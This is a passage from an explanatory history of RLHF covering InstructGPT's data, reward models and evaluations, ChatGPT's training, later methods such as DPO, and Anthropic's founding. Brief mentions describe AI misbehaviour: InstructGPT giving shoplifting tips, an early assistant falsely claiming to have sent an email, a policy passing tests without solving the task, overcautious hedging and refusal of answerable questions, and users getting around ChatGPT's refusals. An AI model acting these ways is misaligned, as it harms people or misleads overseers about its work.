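The researchers trained the first InstructGPT models on these prompts by supervised fine-tuning alone and released them as a trial version in January 2021. Customers could then supply the prompts. The team used only prompts typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, and none from customers' finished products. A notice in the Playground warned customers that OpenAI might train on their prompts. The researchers removed near-duplicates, took at most about 200 prompts from each organization,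 and deleted personal information from the training prompts. They also split the data by customer, so that no customer's prompts were used for both training and testing.

The prompts went into three datasets, and the table gives the number of training prompts in each.

| Dataset | Prompts by labelers | Prompts by customers | Total | What labelers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | Wrote an answer |
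| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | Ranked four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The supervised dataset is less varied than its size suggests, because the team made several prompts from one instruction by attaching different examples to it. Half of the answers to prompts written by labelers were no longer than 18 tokens.

Requests for text such as a story or an advertisement made up 46 percent of customer prompts in the reward model's dataset. Questions, including those about a supplied text, made up 15 percent, requests for ideas 11 percent, and requests for summaries 4 percent. About 96 percent of all the prompts in the dataset were in English.

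### Choosing about 40 labelers

Summaries of Reddit posts rarely touch on anything dangerous, but customers can type whatever they like. The team wanted labelers who would notice harmful or offensive text and respond to it well. It recruited candidates through Upwork and Scale AI and screened them in four ways:

- They flagged sensitive passages, and the researchers checked how often they agreed with their own labels.
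- They ranked several answers to customer prompts, which the researchers checked in the same way.
- They wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers graded these from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

The rough cutoffs were 75 percent agreement and a grade of 6. OpenAI included the last item because it could not legally hire contractors by demographic group but still wanted a team that could collectively recognize offensive content in many areas. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. Because the team was small and worked full-time, the researchers could stay in close contact with it, and they again answered questions in a shared chat room.

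When labeling the training data, labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers told labelers that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more, since those were what the team "really care[d] about". They had not trained the model that way because it would have had to refuse some requests, and they had not worked out which. The final evaluations therefore partly measured InstructGPT against standards that its reward model had not learned.

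### Ranking several answers at once

In the summarization project, a labeler compared two summaries at a time. For InstructGPT, a labeler read between four and nine answers to the same prompt, graded each one and then ranked them. Ranking gives many more comparisons for the same amount of reading, since four answers form 6 pairs and nine form 36.

The researchers trained the reward model on these pairs with the same loss formula as in 2017, but averaged the loss over all the pairs from one prompt. Suppose the model scores four answers 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the labeler ranked them in that order. Three pairs are one point apart, with a loss of 0.31 each, two are two points apart, with a loss of 0.13 each, and one is three points apart, with a loss of 0.05. The average is about 0.21.

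At first the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts together. Each answer in a set of nine appeared in eight pairs, so it could contribute to eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted before it had gone through the data once. The team fixed this by handling all of a prompt's pairs in a single update. This also took much less computation, because the model had to read each answer only once.

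The researchers trained one reward model with 6 billion parameters and used it for policies of every size, the smallest of which had 1.3 billion. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have been more accurate, but its training was less stable and it would have made reinforcement learning require far more compute.

### Pretraining updates during reinforcement learning

The first reinforcement learning runs made the models worse at some things GPT-3 could already do, such as translating French. Ouyang and colleagues called the ability a model loses through alignment an "alignment tax". They wanted it to be small because developers might otherwise choose the more capable, unaligned model.

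Their remedy was to keep doing some pretraining. While PPO trained the policy to score well on customers' prompts, the policy also went on learning to predict text from GPT-3's original training data. They called this version PPO-ptx, and it is the one they mean by InstructGPT unless they say otherwise. It maximizes

average of [r − β log(π/ρ)] + γ × average of log π(x)

The first average is the reward minus the KL penalty, as in the GPT-2 project, with the supervised model as the starting point. The second average is over passages x of pretraining text, and log π(x) is higher when the policy predicts the passage better. The team set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. Training used 256,000 answers, about eight per prompt, and eight pretraining passages for each answer. The passages doubled the training time.

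The researchers also tested a seemingly simpler solution on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising the KL penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. Even with β at 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, the declines on two reading tests did not go away, and the reward dropped sharply. The penalty probably failed to prevent the declines because it applies only to answers the policy gives to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts seldom use.

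The table shows the largest models' scores on four standard tests, without worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better. SQuADv2 has questions about a passage, DROP has questions that also require counting or arithmetic, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of a description.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
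| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

PPO-ptx recovered most of what PPO had lost on SQuADv2 and translation, and beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It hardly helped on DROP, where supervised fine-tuning alone had caused nearly all of the loss. With worked examples in the prompt, the remaining gaps shrank, and PPO-ptx matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and came within two points of it on DROP. OpenAI said in its announcement that the method did not have to compromise GPT-3's capabilities on academic tests, which slightly overstates these results.

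### What labelers preferred

The main test used prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Labelers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85 percent of the time, give or take 3 points. GPT-3 did better when its prompt began with an introduction designed to make it follow instructions. Lowe and Diogo Almeida each spent an hour looking for the best introduction, and Almeida's was chosen. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with this introduction 71 percent of the time.

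In the best-known result, labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The paper's main chart shows this indirectly, by plotting how often labelers preferred each model's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model. Fortune (2022) described InstructGPT as much smaller than GPT-3, but that is true only of the smaller versions.

Customers had written the test prompts for InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore repeated the test on customer prompts written for GPT-3 and got much the same results, though the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse. Newly hired labelers who had produced no training data also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The result therefore did not depend on the tastes of the original 40 labelers, although the new ones came from the same two companies.

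Other researchers were already teaching models to follow instructions through supervised training on academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two such collections, FLAN and T0. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time. Both models did about as well as GPT-3 with an introductory prompt.

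The researchers attributed this to the academic collections' focus on tasks that a program can grade, like classification and question answering, which made up only about 18 percent of what customers wanted. The comparison used prompts from OpenAI's customers and OpenAI's own labelers, and the team used its own reward model to pick the best version of each rival. The result shows that training on customers' requests helps a model serve those customers, but not that InstructGPT would win on academic tasks.

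### What reinforcement learning added

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for part of the improvement over GPT-3. In the main test, GPT-3 did worst, followed by GPT-3 with an introductory prompt, then the supervised model, then the models trained with PPO. At the largest size, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model 73 percent of the time. Adding pretraining updates to PPO had little effect on their preferences.

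At the largest size, the researchers tried five learning rates and several lengths of training for the supervised model, then picked the version that the reward model scored highest. This care matters because the WebGPT project had shown that a carelessly tuned baseline can make RLHF look better than it is.

The comparison still doesn't isolate one cause, because the models differed in several ways. The supervised model learned from short answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of them written by labelers. InstructGPT also learned from the rankings, which came mostly from customers' prompts, so it had more human data and more realistic requests. It also started from a slightly different supervised model, with less training on the demonstrations and some pretraining text mixed in. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an enthusiastic post on a site for MIT Media Lab alumni, called for work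 to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the preference data. The obvious experiment is to train a model to imitate only the answers that labelers ranked highest. The InstructGPT paper did not try this but listed it as an open question.

Lowe told Arize that demonstrations can change a model's behavior drastically, while rankings adjust it more finely. If a model writes only bad summaries, it learns little from people's rankings of them, so it is better to train it on good ones first. Ouyang thought the supervised stage was useful for getting started but not strictly necessary. In an article by Scale (2022), which had supplied some of the labelers, he said that supervised learning was still one of the team's tools, but not the main one.

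Christiano, however, wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that imitation learning "works nearly as well" for OpenAI's income. This is compatible with the 73 percent preference rate, which measures how often people like one answer better, not how much better it is. Customers may not pay more for a small improvement, even if they notice it nearly every time.

Training InstructGPT took far less computing than pretraining GPT-3. The pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each the work a computer does in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second. The largest supervised model took 4.9 and the largest InstructGPT took 60, or about 1.6 percent of the pretraining. These figures leave out the labelers' pay and the team's experimental runs, but Ouyang and colleagues said that the total cost was still a fraction of GPT-3's. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, aligning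 existing models was then a better investment than training larger ones. But InstructGPT depended on the pretraining. OpenAI's announcement described the method as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out with prompts.

### Made-up facts, toxicity and bias

Some of the API tasks, like summarizing a text, require a model to use only the information it is given. On these tasks, InstructGPT models added information that was not in the input 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

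The evidence from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is weaker. At the largest model size, an automatic grader rated 25 percent of GPT-3's answers and 69 percent of InstructGPT's as both true and informative. Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, who had helped create the test, pointed out that the automatic grader was overstating the gains. Human graders found a small but significant improvement, though the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. In the version they published at NeurIPS later that year, they wrote only that it did so more often.

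To measure toxicity, the researchers had the models finish sentences that might lead to offensive text, then scored the results with human labelers and an automatic tool called Perspective. When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that request the two were about equal. When the prompt asked for the most biased and offensive language possible, InstructGPT followed the instruction and was more toxic than GPT-3, with an average toxicity score of 0.40 against 0.29 at the largest model size.

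The training did not reduce bias. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether the mechanic who phones a customer is "he" or "she", and measured how evenly a model divided its probability between them. A score of 1 means no preference. On one set of pairs, CrowS-Pairs, the largest GPT-3 and InstructGPT both scored 0.41. When the prompt asked the model to be respectful, GPT-3 scored 0.36 and InstructGPT scored 0.24, which is worse. The measure is crude, because a model that firmly prefers the less stereotyped sentence also gets a low score. Ouyang and colleagues thought that instructions might make the model more certain of its choices, whether or not these were stereotypes.

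### Good and bad instructions

InstructGPT could follow some kinds of instructions that were very rare in its training data. It wrote a French story about a frog and could describe what a piece of code did. Given the same story request in Swedish, it wrote mostly in English. Ouyang and colleagues thought this promising, since nobody can supervise a model on every task it will be given. But they didn't measure how often InstructGPT followed such instructions, and they picked the example prompts to illustrate the behavior.

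InstructGPT also made simple mistakes. It did write the shopping list for the zucchini recipe, but it began with the same baking instruction as GPT-3 and invented quantities. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The training prompts had contained few false assumptions of this kind. It also hedged on easy questions, such as what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, replying that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspected that their instructions to labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts may have taught the reward model to favor hedging in general.

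The researchers thought InstructGPT's greatest limitation was that it usually did what the user asked, even when that could cause harm. They asked both GPT-3 and InstructGPT how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 continued with more questions, such as how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gave advice, including switching bar codes and bribing an employee. GPT-3 was harmless here only because it continued the list of questions instead of answering. The researchers left refusals for later versions, partly because which requests a model should refuse depends on the product, and partly because a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

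### Aligned to whom?

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group of people, which is more specific than the "human preferences" or "human values" often mentioned in alignment papers. They also described several influences on the model.

The labelers wrote and ranked the answers. Nineteen of them replied to a voluntary survey. Of those who gave a nationality, about 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American, or three or four people in each group. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90 percent had a university degree. The researchers also shaped the results by writing the instructions and settling difficult cases. Customers chose the prompts, and their interests can differ from those of their products' users. For example, a customer might want a model that keeps people on a website as long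 as possible. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had begun with its employees' contacts.

The researchers said they were not presenting any of these groups as the right source of preferences. They also thought one model could not satisfy everyone. Labelers agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time, and the team usually had one person label each comparison to save money.

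The method also tends to turn a majority preference among labelers into a near-certain choice by the model. Suppose 70 percent of labelers prefer answer A to answer B. A reward model that fits their preferences perfectly scores A higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With β at 0.02, and ignoring the pretraining term, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of A over B by e^(0.85/0.02), more than a billion billion. Real training stops far short of this ideal but pushes toward it, and the 30 percent who preferred B have almost no effect on what the model writes.

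OpenAI's announcement acknowledged that the average preference can be the wrong target. It said that when a text affects a minority group more than others, that group's preferences should count for more, and that training in English biased the models toward the values of English-speaking people. Outside OpenAI, Axios reported that the identities, beliefs and experiences of the people who train the models influence how they behave. "InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF" called for reward models that represent conflicting opinions instead of averaging them. An MIT report, *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023), was hopeful overall but asked whether the method would reduce or worsen social inequality, and whose values it would reflect.

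These replies mostly repeat caveats that Ouyang and colleagues had already made, and none showed that a broader group of labelers would have produced a noticeably different model. The team's own experiment is weak evidence that it would not have. The researchers divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72.4 percent of the time, and those of the remaining group 69.6 percent of the time. All five groups came from the same pool, so the test could not show how well the models would predict the choices of people with very different views. Lowe told Arize that moving beyond the average labeler was among the things that interested him most, and that OpenAI did not want to be a "moral dictator".

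In a checklist attached to the NeurIPS version of the InstructGPT paper, the researchers said they had not reported the labelers' hourly wage or the total they spent on pay. In a survey of 19 labelers, 17 agreed that the pay was fair.

### Release

API customers could choose the InstructGPT models for a year before OpenAI made them the default on January 27, 2022. By the end of that trial, about half of the API's traffic went through them, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*. OpenAI said the change was the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product. It published the InstructGPT paper in March.

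The traffic is useful evidence because it reflects the choices of paying customers, who could still use GPT-3, rather than the judgments of OpenAI's labelers. It does not show which part of the training customers valued, since the first models in the trial had learned only from demonstrations. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told VentureBeat that safer and more aligned models were doing much better in the market.

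According to a footnote in the announcement, OpenAI trained the models it released to customers on the same human feedback as those in the paper, but with a "slightly different" method that it would describe in a later publication. The percentages in the paper therefore apply to research models closely related to the product. OpenAI also continued to review customers' applications before they went live, offer filters for unsafe text and watch for misuse.

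Few people outside the software industry noticed the release. When Ouyang and Lowe spoke to Arize, ChatGPT was already famous, but Ouyang said many people still didn't know that anyone could try InstructGPT.

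## ChatGPT and the method's place in OpenAI's products

In 2022 two groups at OpenAI were using human feedback to build assistants. One continued the InstructGPT work, which Schulman later called the company's flagship reinforcement learning effort because its models went to paying customers. The other was Schulman's team, which had built WebGPT and wanted its successor to hold a conversation. ChatGPT came from Schulman's team, but its training data included InstructGPT's.

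### A chat assistant built on GPT-3.5

Schulman described the project to Patel in 2024. Google researchers had already published papers on two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA. Schulman thought the chatbots were very good at conversation but better suited to entertainment, such as talking in character, than to practical work like reorganizing a user's code.

The team started from GPT-3.5, a stronger successor to GPT-3 that finished training in early 2022. GPT-3.5 was good at writing code, and the researchers soon found that the assistant could help programmers. They also gave the assistant WebGPT's ability to browse the web, but later emphasized browsing less because GPT-3.5 had already learned so much from its training text.

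Early versions sometimes claimed abilities they did not have. The assistant might, for instance, reply that it had sent an email when asked to do so. Schulman recalled that about 30 training examples, mixed in with the rest, were enough to correct this. The examples explained that the model could not do certain things, and it then also stopped claiming abilities that the examples did not mention.

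After GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, people at OpenAI focused on it and "forgot about chat for a little while". OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-4 with the instruction-following group's methods. The results were occasionally amazing, but the model also made things up and sometimes wrote what Schulman called "pretty unhinged" text.

The assistant's first testers had not been very enthusiastic either. Schulman told Manke that 30 or 40 friends and family members basically liked it but nobody raved about it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a similar account to Fortune's Jeremy Kahn, who reported in *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023) that testers were unsure what to talk to it about. For a while OpenAI tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions instead, but it lacked the right data.

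Schulman's team kept working on chat and eventually combined the two groups' datasets, partly because chat was easier for labelers to judge. An instruction-following model has to continue a text "in a nice or helpful way", which Schulman considered poorly defined for both the labeler and the model. People already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation, so their judgments gave the model a more consistent personality. The chat models also described their own limits more sensibly.

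### Training on conversations

According to OpenAI's launch post, ChatGPT used the same methods as InstructGPT, with small changes in data collection. For supervised fine-tuning, trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could consult model-written suggestions. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data to dialogue and mixed it with these conversations.

To collect comparisons, OpenAI had trainers talk with the chatbot, then picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and asked trainers to rank them. The rest of the training followed InstructGPT's, and OpenAI repeated the process several times.

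In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), OpenAI's Jan Leike said that the people ranking answers looked for ones that were helpful, truthful and not toxic, as with InstructGPT. They also wanted the assistant to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, make plain that it was an AI, and decline tasks it was not supposed to do. Unlike InstructGPT, ChatGPT refused many harmful requests, although users soon found ways around the refusals.

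ChatGPT often introduced its answers with the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI". Leike said nobody had explicitly put it there, but the people ranking answers had rated it highly. The launch post describes this repetition and ChatGPT's long-windedness as flaws. It attributes them to trainers who preferred longer, more thorough-looking answers, and to overoptimization, which OpenAI's researchers had already studied in the summarization models.

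ChatGPT also wrote plausible answers that were false, and OpenAI gave several reasons why this was hard to fix:

- Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against.
- Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly.
- In supervised fine-tuning, the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but trainers write what they know themselves. A model that learns to imitate them may therefore learn to state things it has no basis for.

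### Which models used reinforcement learning

OpenAI said in January 2022 that it trained the InstructGPT models in its API by a "slightly different" method from the one in the paper, but many outside researchers assumed that these models had gone through reinforcement learning. Late in 2022 the company published an index for researchers that described how each model was trained. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used the index to reconstruct the sequence of models.

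| Model | Starting point | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | The largest GPT-3 | None |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and highly rated outputs |
| code-davinci-002 | A descendant of GPT-3 | Text and billions of lines of code |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and highly rated outputs |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | PPO against a reward model |
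| gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | Optimization for chat |

OpenAI called the supervised method FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy". Labelers rated earlier models' answers on a scale of 1 to 7, and OpenAI fine-tuned the new model on the answers that got a 7, along with answers written by people. This resembles best-of-n with a person in place of the reward model, except that the model learns to imitate the selected answers.

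According to the index, the InstructGPT models that API customers had adopted by January 2022 were not trained with reinforcement learning, so their popularity is little evidence of how well PPO works.

FeedME also resembles an experiment that the InstructGPT paper left open, in which a model would imitate only the answers that labelers liked best. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 therefore gives some idea of what a reward model and PPO add, but the test is not clean because OpenAI may also have used newer data for text-davinci-003. Leike has also said that the highly rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, so some may have come from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

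### Comparing text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on November 28, 2022, two days before ChatGPT. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared the model with its predecessor on several tasks. Scale had supplied the human feedback for the new model and was promoting its own software for comparing models, so it was not neutral, but the results were mixed.

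One task was to label 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. When the prompt included four worked examples, text-davinci-002 got 91.6 percent right and the newer text-davinci-003 got 87.2 percent. The difference is 11 reviews and could be chance. Without examples, text-davinci-003's accuracy was more than 30 percent higher than text-davinci-002's, and about equal to text-davinci-002's accuracy with examples. This improvement mattered for a public chatbot because people new to writing prompts rarely include examples.

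The newer model, text-davinci-003, also wrote better verse. It rhymed when asked for a rhyming poem, while text-davinci-002 mostly did not. It was wordier too. Its summaries of Wikipedia introductions were about 65 percent longer, and when Scale asked for a summary in one sentence, it used 42 words on average, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002. Longer answers can contain more useful information, but labelers' known preference for length probably explains part of the change.

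Ye and colleagues tested the models on 21 datasets covering nine language-understanding tasks, such as answering questions about a passage and identifying the names in a text. Text-davinci-003 was about as good as text-davinci-002 on most tasks and worse on a few. They concluded that RLHF made answers more humanlike without giving the model much new knowledge for solving tasks.

Fine-tuning of either kind could even lower scores. In one test, models had to identify the opinion a laptop review expressed about a particular feature. With three worked examples in the prompt, code-davinci-002, which had no training on human feedback, was right 97 percent of the time. Both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 scored between 85 and 86 percent. The researchers ran code-davinci-002 on only 100 reviews, but the gap is too large to be due to chance alone.

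The questions in tests like these have one correct answer, so the tests don't measure most of what RLHF is supposed to improve. Scale's poetry tasks and prompts without examples are closer to what API customers usually wanted, and the results on them suggest a modest gain from PPO.

### A low-key release

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview". Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, said in an interview with the venture capital firm a16z that OpenAI planned to spend six months making GPT-4 safer and released ChatGPT to get feedback from researchers that would help. She added that in the week before the release, OpenAI worried that ChatGPT wasn't good enough.

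Other accounts give commercial motives. Willison (2023), a software developer's blog, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI mainly wanted to avoid being upstaged by other companies. Kahn noted that the company was raising money at the time, though OpenAI called this a coincidence. Brockman described the release as almost a last resort after the expert chatbots failed. These motives are compatible, and all the accounts date from after ChatGPT became famous.

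OpenAI's staff thought the release was low-risk because GPT-3.5 was already available through the API. Schulman told Heaven that the main worry was made-up facts, and that ChatGPT had been somewhat more factual and safer than other models in limited tests before the launch.

More than a million people tried ChatGPT within five days, according to Kahn. Altman said he would have expected about a tenth of the attention it got. Estimates of its user numbers after that vary widely. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported for Reuters that the bank UBS estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, using data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic. The New York Times reported more than 30 million users after two months and about five million visits a day. Willison considered this more reliable because it came from people who knew the actual numbers.

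### What RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success

ChatGPT had a stronger base model than the GPT-3 of 2020. It was also trained on examples of good conversations and with RLHF, and anyone could use it on a free website. OpenAI published no paper on ChatGPT and no test scores in its launch post, so there is no direct measurement of how much each difference mattered.

The best available comparison with ChatGPT is text-davinci-003, which did not become famous even though it had a strong base model and RLHF. It belonged to the same GPT-3.5 family, had gone through the same kind of reinforcement learning, and came out in the same week. But OpenAI offered it to software developers and did not promote it to the public. Schulman told Patel that putting a chat interface on this model would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT, although it was less factual and less aware of its limits.

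The people who built ChatGPT mostly attributed its popularity to its accessibility. Leike told Heaven that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year, and Schulman said that the models did not differ substantially on standard benchmarks. Schulman also told Manke that people learned from one another how to use ChatGPT, which helped it spread. But Leike said that the team did not really know why it had gone viral.

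This explains why the public noticed in November 2022 and not earlier. It doesn't show that a free website would have been as popular with an untuned model. GPT-3 often responded to a question with more questions, and most visitors would probably have given up. Some training on human judgments was necessary, but it remains uncertain whether it had to be reinforcement learning.

Schulman thought that a team could have come fairly close to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning, but that fine-tuning once on human-written answers would not have been enough. A model can't imitate such answers perfectly, however good they are. The team would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers and the model trained on the corrections, which Schulman said "looks a bit more like RL". Like RLHF, this process lets people correct mistakes that the model actually makes.

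After ChatGPT's release, Christiano argued that supervised training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect as RLHF. One objection is that comparisons give developers finer control, because it is hard to write enough example conversations to teach a model to avoid every kind of offensive remark. Such remarks had been a problem for earlier public chatbots. Christiano replied that the main problem with those chatbots was their much weaker base models.

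The effect of the conversational data supports part of Christiano's case. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that the data had a big positive impact, and 30 examples were enough to stop most of the false claims about sending emails. But OpenAI had both FeedME and PPO available in 2022, and used PPO for its two releases that November. The evidence suggests that RLHF made ChatGPT noticeably better, but that a version trained by repeated supervised fine-tuning would still have been popular.

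### Feedback from people, models and programs

After ChatGPT, OpenAI replaced its separate instruction-following models with chat models. It offered gpt-3.5-turbo to developers at a tenth of the price of text-davinci-003. Post-training, the training done after pretraining, also became a larger source of improvement. In 2024 Patel pointed out that the then-current GPT-4 had an Elo score about 100 points higher than the original, and Schulman said that most of the gain came from post-training. Chatbots' Elo scores are based on people's choices between two models' answers, and a 100-point lead means that people would prefer the newer model's answer about 64 percent of the time.

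By 2025 and 2026, developers were using several methods that replace part of the original process. In AI-generated feedback, a language model compares answers in place of a labeler, usually by following written principles. People still write the principles but no longer have to apply them to every pair of answers. Anthropic has trained its Claude models with a method of this kind, Constitutional AI, since 2023. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that Claude produces many kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. The constitution is a long description of how Claude should behave, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the constitution's role in training as crucial.

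Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the comparisons but removes the separate reward model and PPO. It relies on the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the original model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β). Turning the formula around gives the reward that a policy implies:

r = β log(π/ρ) + a constant for each prompt

As before, π and ρ are the answer's probabilities under the policy and the original model. The constant cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so engineers can put these implied rewards directly into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the policy until the formula predicts people's choices.

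Suppose β is 0.1, and the policy is e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the original model to give answer A and 1/e² times as likely to give answer B. The implied rewards are 0.2 and −0.2, so the policy predicts that a person will prefer A about 60 percent of the time. If people choose A more often than that, training makes A even more likely relative to B.

DPO is simpler to run than PPO, but in its basic form the policy learns only from a fixed set of answers. If it starts to write in a way those answers don't cover, nobody corrects it until people compare new answers. OpenAI began offering DPO to its customers, and *Model-Maxxing* (Bigio, 2025), a workshop by a member of its developer-experience team, taught the method alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement fine-tuning.

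Reinforcement fine-tuning is a version of reinforcement learning that uses automatically checked answers. The developer supplies prompts and a grader, such as a program that compares the answer to a math problem with the known solution. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the system generates several answers to each prompt, scores them with the grader and updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning to train its own reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, according to its 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6.

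Automatic checking rejects a false solution that would convince a person comparing answers. But it requires a developer to write the reward, which RLHF was meant to avoid. A policy rewarded when its code passes a set of tests can learn to pass them without solving the task.

Human comparisons are still useful for judging qualities that no program can check, such as whether a letter has the right tone or an explanation suits a beginner. They can also show whether a model that grades answers agrees with people. The GPT-5.6 report lists information from users, human trainers and researchers among the model's training data. Trainers may write answers, compare them or do both, so the report doesn't show how much of the reward depends on their comparisons. OpenAI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra attributes part of that model's better alignment to changes in "our grading during reinforcement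 learning", which could mean grading by people, models or programs.

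## Anthropic: the researchers who left OpenAI, and what they built

On December 29, 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues. They were planning a project that would probably focus more on research and less on products. Within weeks Amodei, his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen other employees had left, including Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Chris Olah and Jack Clark. Amanda Askell left early in 2021. They founded Anthropic that year.

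The founders have given two main reasons for leaving OpenAI, their beliefs about scaling and alignment and a lack of trust. In Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei said that his group believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power. They also believed that scaling alone would not give a model good values, so it needed alignment work. They trusted one another and wanted to work together. By June 2026 he was putting more weight on trust, telling Bloomberg that there was no point in arguing with people he did not trust and whose vision he did not share, as Business Today (2026) reported.

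A Wall Street Journal account that To Vima republished, based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies, also describes personal conflict. Amodei felt he got too little credit for GPT-2 and GPT-3 and fought to keep Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, off the language-model work. When Sam Altman asked him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo that contrasted "market" companies, which try to do good by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address the dangers of AI. His ideal was three quarters public good and one quarter market.

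None of these accounts mentions a dispute about human feedback. OpenAI was building InstructGPT at the time and was using the method in its product a year later, so the founders probably did not leave because the company was neglecting the method.

### Who went and who did not

Author lists give a rough measure of how much of OpenAI's experience with human feedback moved to Anthropic. The table shows who co-wrote both a main OpenAI paper and at least one of Anthropic's first two papers about its assistant, from December 2021 and April 2022.

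| Project | Number of authors | Also on Anthropic's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games and robots, 2017 | 6 | Amodei, Brown |
| Atari games with demonstrations, 2018 | 6 | Amodei |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 8 | Amodei, Brown |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 9 | Amodei |
| Book summaries, 2021 | 7 | None |
| WebGPT, 2021 | 18 | None |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 20 | Askell |

That is three people out of more than 40. Amodei describes himself on his website as the "co-inventor" of RLHF, which is fair for the version with deep neural networks but leaves out the earlier work that the 2017 paper built on. Askell is an author of the InstructGPT paper, which lists Anthropic as her new employer.

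Most of the people who had done the day-to-day work on language did not join Anthropic. Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Ryan Lowe and John Schulman stayed at OpenAI. Paul Christiano left a month after Amodei and founded a separate nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and Geoffrey Irving was already at DeepMind. Anthropic's founders were stronger in other areas. Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and McCandlish and Jared Kaplan had worked on scaling laws.

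### A prompt as the first assistant

Anthropic's researchers started with the simplest method they could think of. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wanted a text assistant that could attempt any task, because a general assistant can fail in many ways and so shows where alignment methods fall short. They defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless:

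- A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for missing details and suggests a better approach when a request is misguided.
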